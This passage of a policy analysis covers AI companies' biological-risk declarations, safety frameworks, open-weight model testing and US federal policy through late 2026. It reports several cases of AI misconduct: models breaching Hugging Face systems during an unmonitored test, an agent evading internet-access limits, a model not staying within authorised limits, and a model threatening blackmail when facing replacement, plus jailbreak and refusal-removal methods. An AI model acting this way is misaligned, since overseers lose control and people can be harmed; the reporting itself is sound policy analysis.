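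Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match them before going ahead. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it currently measures this speedup only for AI research. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger either promise.

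The new policy still protects the 2025 safeguards despite the lost pledge. Anthropic committed to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help novices make known weapons, whatever its competitors do. It gave up more at the next threshold. In 2025 it expected that a model able to substantially help a state's weapons programme would need ASL-4 safeguards. For help with novel weapons, it now commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and recommends considerably stronger security for the whole industry.

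The obvious objection to the new promises is that they stop applying when competitors are close, which is when a pledge to pause matters most. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company made a similar prediction in February 2024, telling Obsolete's author that voluntary rules work only until companies get close to human-level AI and competition takes over. Anthropic would reply that dropping the promise openly was better than breaking it later. That is a good argument for honesty, but it implies that the earlier promise was never as firm as it had sounded.

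In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The board and the Trust used to hear of the chief executive's decision before the company went ahead, but now they usually hear after he has approved a report. However, both must give explicit approval if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating the risk anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

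### Evidence that the rules did bind

In 2025 both companies accepted burdens that no government had imposed, such as extra computation and wrongly blocked biology questions. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop the classifiers, and describes the burden on the company as reasonable. The releases are real but limited evidence that the companies will follow their own rules, because the rules had not yet required either company to give up anything it badly wanted.

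OpenAI faced a harder test over cybersecurity in August 2026. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, its next main model, had reached the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

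The framework was one cause, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited an incident in July, when the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI then made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more computation.

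OpenAI also followed its framework only in part. The 2025 version calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused some of the work and slowed the rest. It had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework when Astra might already have reached that level.

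OpenAI showed further restraint in September. The Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned release is the biggest sacrifice among these steps, and it is hard to explain as a mere gesture.

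Anthropic, by contrast, argued that August that a pause was unnecessary for its own models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that this reversed the two companies' usual positions. Three months later Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next models, partly to protect their weights. In February the company had dropped its general promise to pause, and in April it had clarified that it remained free to pause.

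## Did other developers make the same declaration?

Google was the only other leading developer to make a clear declaration in 2025. It made one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August, between OpenAI's two declarations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put filters on Grok 4 because of its skill in biology, but did not explain this until six weeks after release. Meta and the leading Chinese developers declared nothing. An attacker can choose any of these models, so the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT protect the public only if the alternatives are less capable or equally well guarded.

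| Model | Release in 2025 | Published tests of biological ability | Declaration | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Not at release, later in a technical report | No | Google's ordinary safeguards |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April | Described without scores | No | None that Meta can enforce after a download |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May | None known | No | None that DeepSeek can enforce after a download |
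| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | Yes, dated 20 August | In substance, but with no threshold | Filters for biological and chemical weapons |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 11 July | None known | No | None that Moonshot can enforce after a download |
| Alibaba Qwen3 Thinking | 25 July | None known | No | None that Alibaba can enforce after a download |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | Yes, at release | Yes | Blocking, monitoring and account bans |

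"None known" refers only to what the companies published. They may have run tests and kept the results to themselves.

### Google's two Gemini releases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March without publishing any information about safety tests, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, Google's term for a system card, because it considered the release experimental. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and said in it that a further report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

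On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), their open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, cites paragraph VIII of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which asks companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models.

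The complaint about timing was fair, since calling a model experimental does not reduce the risk when anyone can use it. The claim that Google had broken a specific promise was weaker, because the commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model, and in paragraph VIII companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

By the time the letter appeared, Google had published a much fuller report on Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google's safety framework sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", and puts an alert threshold below each one to give early warning. The first CBRN level describes a model that substantially increases the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model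 had reached the alert threshold and that the company could not rule out the critical level. Google therefore added safeguards as a precaution, following nearly the same reasoning as Anthropic had for Opus 4.

Google based the decision mainly on the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would raise a motivated attacker's chance of success. They thought it would help substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. But Google did not publish their estimates, and the experts disagreed about an attack's chance of success without AI. Deep Think also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test, but its longer answers did not consistently solve all the key problems. Outside testers found mistakes in them that only an expert would notice. Those mistakes would hinder novices most,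 and the critical level is mainly about people without expert help.

Google's safeguards resembled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It tried to block dangerous answers, limited how much each person could use the model, reviewed conversations afterwards and could close accounts. It published no figures on how well these measures worked. The online post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized Google for not even specifying whether it used classifiers to block answers. Google's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the company's argument that the safeguards were adequate, but outsiders could not read that argument.

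### Grok 4's late safety documents

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with no safety report. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics were asking which tests the company had run and whether the results called for extra safeguards. One of them pointed to undocumented behaviour, such as the model searching for Musk's opinions before answering political questions.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, reports that Grok 4 scored 47% through the API and 44% in the web version on a test of finding errors in biological protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On SecureBio's virology test, the two versions scored 60% and 71% respectively, compared with 22.1% for experts. The virology comparison is inexact because xAI used only the questions without images, but the gap is very large. The company described biology as the "area of highest concern".

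xAI wrote that, because of this ability, it had put filters on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological or chemical weapons. With its safeguards in place, it rated the overall risk of misuse as low. That rating depends on the filters, and xAI did not explain how they worked or how often they failed. It did report that Grok 4 answered almost none of a large set of harmful requests, and about 1% when it added jailbreaks. The critic who had faulted Google's report called xAI's claims dubious.

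This was in substance a declaration, since xAI publicly applied extra protections because of the model's biological ability. But xAI did not name a threshold that Grok 4 might have crossed or say when it had switched on the filters. For at least six weeks, people outside the company could not tell whether a model that beat experts at virology had any special protection.

xAI was quicker with later models. It dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November, the day it released the model, and described similar filters. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, it acknowledged that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier to develop CBRN weapons.

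### Why downloadable models cannot carry the same safeguards

Most of the protections that accompanied the declarations, such as classifiers and account bans, run on the developer's own computers. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer cannot see their messages, ban them, or add a new filter after discovering a jailbreak. The user can also leave out any filter supplied with the model.

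ASL-3's security measures also serve no purpose for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights. Companies that run these models for customers can monitor how they are used, but an attacker can avoid those companies.

The developer can still try to make the model itself safer before release by removing dangerous material from its training data or teaching it to refuse. These measures are weaker because a user who has the weights can train the model further. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an industry critic wrote that people who control the weights can "easily disable safeguards". A developer that finds a dangerous capability in an open-weight model therefore has little choice but to keep the weights private.

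### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss-120b and its smaller sibling, gpt-oss-20b. It released both on 5 August, about two weeks after the Trump administration endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. The ordinary version of the larger model scored below OpenAI's thresholds for High capability, but attackers could modify it. OpenAI therefore tried to produce the most dangerous version that a skilled attacker could make.

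Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, after which it refused almost nothing and was as capable as before. They trained another version, with access to a web browser, to do as well as possible on biology.

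OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. On SecureBio's tests, the two retrained versions scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

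OpenAI had also cut the biology in several of gpt-oss's training datasets by about half, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same cut. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to make open-weight models safe by filtering their training data, although a stricter filter might work better.

OpenAI's second argument was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI did not retrain the Chinese models as it had retrained its own, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That underestimate supports its argument about gpt-oss, but it also means that similar help was already available without monitoring.

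The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High is less secure, because it depends on o3 being below High too. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High nineteen days before it released gpt-oss, and it did the same for gpt-5-thinking two days after, although neither scored much better than o3. A retrained gpt-oss performing at about o3's level was therefore close to models that OpenAI considered worth safeguarding. A High classification would have made it very hard to release the gpt-oss weights, whereas for ChatGPT agent it meant adding safeguards that OpenAI had already built.

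An outside review found the same gap in OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI asked METR to suggest improvements to the test, but only ones that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) listed 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's tally was eight. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them.

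METR asked because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the remaining test, on finding faults in laboratory protocols, seemed likely to decide whether a model counted as High. Gpt-oss fell well short of the experts on that test, even with extra training aimed at it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

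Wallace and colleagues recognised that comparing each release with what is already available has limits, because a series of open-weight models could together reach High even if each added only a little danger. They warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to stop users from training a model for harmful tasks. They also recommended more investment in defences against biological attacks, which would help whatever model an attacker used.

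### Which developers classify their models now

A developer can formally classify a model's biological capability only if it has set thresholds to compare the model with. By July 2026, five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had published a safety framework. The table shows the index's grades, from A+ to F, and how each company classifies its models.

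| Developer | Biological classification | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | High for GPT-5.6 and GPT-Rosalind-6 | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Has critical capability levels for CBRN | C | C | C+ | C |
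| Meta | Has a framework, but reviewers criticised undisclosed thresholds | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No framework | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | Tests models under its framework | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | No framework | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not rated | F | F | F |

Among developers of closed models, Anthropic and OpenAI have made the clearest statements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate safety report for Google's next main model, published under a framework that still covers CBRN risks. xAI assessed CBRN risks in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and included a section on biological and chemical safeguards in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*.

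The situation is worse for open-weight models. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish model weights and don't have their own frameworks, although Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not in the index.

### What the independent ratings show

The index is a useful record of what companies publish, but a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would get a low grade. Seven experts reviewed the evidence on 37 indicators and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall grade also covers topics such as whistleblowing and military use, so the columns for risk assessment and safety frameworks are more relevant to biology. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra.

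Comparisons with Chinese companies need care because, as the institute noted, they operate under binding national rules and tend to follow government standards, while American companies more often make voluntary promises. However, the institute found that none of China's binding rules explicitly addressed frontier risks, so Chinese law does not make up for the missing frameworks.

The grades have not improved much since the declarations. Between December and July, grades fell for four of the eight companies rated both times, stayed the same for three and rose only for Meta. Reviewers credited Meta with publishing more detail about possible threats but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Some grades may have fallen because the institute had added two indicators on real-world harms and military use.

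The reviewers also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship models they examined. Anthropic's planning trial was central to its decision on Opus 4, but the company had not run another for the model in the index. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

Google and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened earlier promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. One of the index's reviewers blamed a condition shared by "all the developers" that lets them apply their rules less strictly when competitors have no similar ones. Four of the nine companies have no framework, so a developer that wants to use this exception will be able to cite one of them once its models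 are capable enough.

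## How did the US government respond?

The federal government made no visible response to the three declarations. No official, agency or member of Congress appears to have commented publicly on the biological ability of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 by name. The government's AI testing body had early access to all three under voluntary agreements, but it published nothing about their biology. The Trump administration first set up a process for reviewing the most capable models out of concern about hacking, in June 2026, a year after Anthropic released Opus 4.

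| Date | Federal step | Duty on AI developers | Treatment of biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | None | One of the risks that CAISI tests for by agreement |
| 23 July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None | Voluntary tests of AI models, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | None | No exemption for state laws on catastrophic risk |
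| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | None | Not mentioned |
| 12 June 2026 | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Binding, for two models | None, by Anthropic's account |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None enforceable in law | General promises about controls and audits |

### What officials said

In February 2025, before the first declaration, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". On 3 June, twelve days after Anthropic released Opus 4, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He kept biological risk on the list of things to test but did not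 mention Opus 4.

Federal documents did name the declared models for other purposes. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, comparing them with American models that included GPT-5 and Opus 4. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is relevant to biological misuse because it suggests that an attacker would find the Chinese models easier to use. But CAISI was examining the weaknesses of DeepSeek's products, and it did not assess whether GPT-5 or Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon.

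Officials' public silence is weak evidence of what they believed, because government specialists may have discussed the declarations privately with the companies. Both companies had also described their steps as precautions, so officials had no finding to confirm or dispute.

The most prominent official comment about either company in 2025 was an attack on Anthropic by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 14 October he wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a rush of state AI bills that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who argued that some fear of AI was appropriate.

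Dario Amodei replied a week later in a statement that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

Amodei answered the charge about start-ups fairly well, but his reply does not settle the question of motive. Anthropic's main competitors are large companies, and strict rules on safeguards would be hardest on those that publish their model weights. But Anthropic had first put the ASL-3 safeguards on its own model at its own expense, which it did not need to do if it only wanted to burden its rivals. A sceptic could answer that going first made its case for regulation more persuasive. Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic's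 biology results were wrong.

### What the government tested

The testing arrangements date from the Biden administration. In August 2024, the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both reports included scores on biology research tasks, so outsiders could compare government results with the companies' own.

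No comparable report on the declared models appears to have followed. Anthropic wrote in its Opus 4 system card that the two institutes had tested the model before release for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that CAISI had received early access to gpt-5-thinking and evaluated its biological and chemical abilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT agent, and had been evaluating OpenAI's models in biology, chemistry and other sensitive fields for more than a year.

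In that September account, OpenAI described the British institute's work on biological misuse in detail but said much less about CAISI's. CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT agent's account security that were unrelated to biology, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both companies could tell the public that the government had tested their models, but the public could not see whether the testers agreed with the classification. The government missed an opportunity by not publishing its scores, because neither company's own tests had settled whether its models had reached the threshold. It could have published the scores without dangerous detail, as it did in 2024.

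Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Unclassified tests cannot draw on classified knowledge of weapons programmes, so CAISI also works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. It also evaluates foreign models and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. It has no power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

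MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is about right for biological testing, since it was voluntary before and after June 2025. The word "demonstrable" fits awkwardly with the declarations, though, because Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on risks they could not rule out. An agency looking for demonstrated risks could reasonably put its effort elsewhere.

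The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The plan accepted that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI evaluate leading models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and build a set of tests with security agencies and research institutions. One stated reason was that foreign adversaries would probably soon have models with the same risks as American ones. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from an archive of AI policy documents, does not require developers to submit models, act on the results or apply safeguards. The plan's one proposal for enforceable biosecurity rules concerned laboratories. Institutions that receive federal research money would have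 to use suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers, and the government would check this itself rather than rely on the institutions' assurances.

Unlike a chatbot's safeguards, DNA screening works whichever AI model an attacker has used, including a downloaded one. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed both the screening proposal and the plan for CAISI to test models. But in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (2025), she advised CAISI not to copy the companies, whose system cards described many costly biology tests. She thought an agency with limited money should start from the worst outcome, a pandemic, and test for the abilities that would make one more likely.

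Hopkins also wanted CAISI to offer tests to the developers of a few specialised biological models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences. In her view, language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a weapon, while some specialised models could also increase the harm that the worst possible weapon could do. Anthropic's CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High thresholds addressed the first danger.

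### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Congress was arguing about whether states should be able to regulate AI. On 22 May, the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing their laws on AI models for ten years. A House committee had drafted the clause earlier that month, so the timing was a coincidence. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption, but the bill set no federal AI standard to replace the state laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the clause was in it.

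Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents included Republican governors and many state attorneys general, who objected to losing their powers while Congress passed nothing of its own. Most of the public argument was about children's safety, deepfakes and the rights of musicians and other artists.

Two weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency law. Even Anthropic did not base its case on biology. Amodei opened the article with a staged test in which the company's newest model, faced with replacement, threatened to reveal a user's affair.

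Republican senators tried to save the clause by tying it to federal broadband money, and then by negotiating a five-year version with exceptions. That compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The senators were less united than the margin suggests, because the clause was certain to fail by the time they voted, and even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it.

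Three weeks later the White House took a milder position in the Action Plan. It recommended steering AI-related federal money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations", but said the government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) considered this a sensible retreat from the moratorium. He had trouble identifying any significant AI-related funding that the government could withhold. He also doubted another idea in the plan, that the Federal Communications Commission could use a 1934 telecommunications law to override state AI laws broadly.

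The White House also recommended reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) existing investigations and orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation. This made the FTC less likely to use its power to act against deceptive claims on a company that broke its own safety framework.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department was to form a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers, including Sacks, to draft a bill to override state AI laws that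 conflicted with federal policy.

The draft bill would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, and the advisers could add other subjects. Trump did not ask them to protect laws about catastrophic risk. He also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. States that required companies to publish their safety frameworks could reasonably worry that this included their laws.

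The order was much weaker than the moratorium the Senate had rejected five months earlier, because state laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. But the administration was now working against the only American laws that were making company frameworks enforceable, and it had no federal equivalent.

### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

Cybersecurity prompted a change in federal AI policy in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws, and OpenAI announced a specialised cyber model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits these releases with "effectively reshaping the administration's approach to AI policy". It describes months of argument between officials worried about national security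 and officials who feared that government reviews would stifle innovation.

The second group nearly blocked the executive order. In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony and then cancelled it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks, who had left the government by then, reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China. The revised order he signed on 2 June gave the government early access to models for at most 30 days, compared with 90 in earlier drafts.

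Participation is voluntary for developers at every step. Federal agencies create a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model under development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump expressly ruled out interpreting any of this as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

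The order does not mention biology, and it would not cover a model that could greatly help a novice make a pathogen but had no special skill at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. NIST has only an advisory role, so CAISI, the NIST center whose remit includes biological testing, has little part in the main federal process for seeing models before release. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the models that are best at hacking tend to be strong in biology too, and a developer that has submitted a model could agree to other tests.

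National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) called the order the administration's first action "to directly confront the national security implications" of advanced models. The Action Plan had already recommended voluntary evaluations to address those implications, but the order went further by setting deadlines for named agencies.

Those agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official confirmed in August that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not published it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn from them. Hiding the rules about who must be ready for a review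 and what happens afterwards is harder to justify. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) compared the framework with older export controls on encryption and computer hardware, under which the government published its technical thresholds but kept its assessment methods classified.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The department used export-control law, which treats giving sensitive technology to a foreigner as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. The shutdown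 lasted nineteen days, according to De Mooy.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said that no one had found a universal jailbreak. A US official confirmed the directive, but the government's assessment of the danger is not public, so Anthropic's account of the evidence is the only one available.

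National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known use of export controls against a specific leading AI model on national security grounds. Export-control law was also in force in 2025, so officials could have tried the same method if they had thought the biological safeguards on Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent were inadequate. Nobody knows whether it would have survived a court challenge, and no evidence has emerged that anyone considered it.

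The directive also gives companies less assurance that the review is voluntary. De Mooy wrote that the review process had run for eight weeks on government pressure, and that developers had probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. During that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group of customers for two weeks before making it more widely available. A developer that declines a voluntary review now knows that the government has another way to stop its model. But officials decide whether to use that power, and so far they have used it over hacking concerns.

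### The White House accord and the 2026 election

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary and that no court could enforce it.

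Seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made similar promises at the White House in July 2023. They told President Biden that they would have their models tested inside and outside the company before release, with biological and cyber risks among the priorities. The new accord could add to this if auditors are free to question a company's judgement about a model's abilities, but it would change little if they are limited to checking procedure, as Anthropic's outside reviewer was in 2025.

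Five weeks later, in the 3 November elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. It is not clear how many of them were thinking about dangerous models rather than electricity bills or jobs.

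The new majority cannot easily turn that mood into law. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes until January 2029. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Some Republicans are willing to go further than the president, and MeriTalk reported in November that one has co-sponsored a bill for compulsory NSA reviews that would cover biological weapons. The Democrats will find investigations easier, because from January their committee chairs can demand documents from companies and agencies without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues listed the companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats and their allies had raised.

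### Whether the declarations changed federal policy

Judging by the dates of the main decisions, the declarations seem to have had little effect on federal policy in 2025. Trump commissioned the Action Plan in January, and the more than 10,000 public comments that the House Science Committee mentioned came in before the first declaration. Hopkins traced the plan's rule on synthetic DNA to an earlier executive order, and wrote that her centre had recommended several of the biosecurity provisions. CAISI inherited its biological testing from the AI Safety Institute, and the House drafted the moratorium before Anthropic released Opus 4.

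Officials finished the Action Plan two months after the first declaration, so the declarations could have influenced its wording. Officials may have taken the biological risk more seriously because two leading developers did. But the plan's testing provisions are close to what the government had been doing since 2024.

The administration's reaction to Mythos shows what a developer's warning could achieve. Anthropic released Mythos to a limited group in April 2026, and within two months the president had signed an order on it despite opposition from some of his most influential supporters. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026) describes the administration's earlier actions as mostly about reducing regulation. Three biological declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had not led to a similar change.

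One likely reason is that the evidence was more definite for Mythos. It could find flaws in software that governments, banks and hospitals were using, and experts could check each one. The companies' biology tests gave less definite evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

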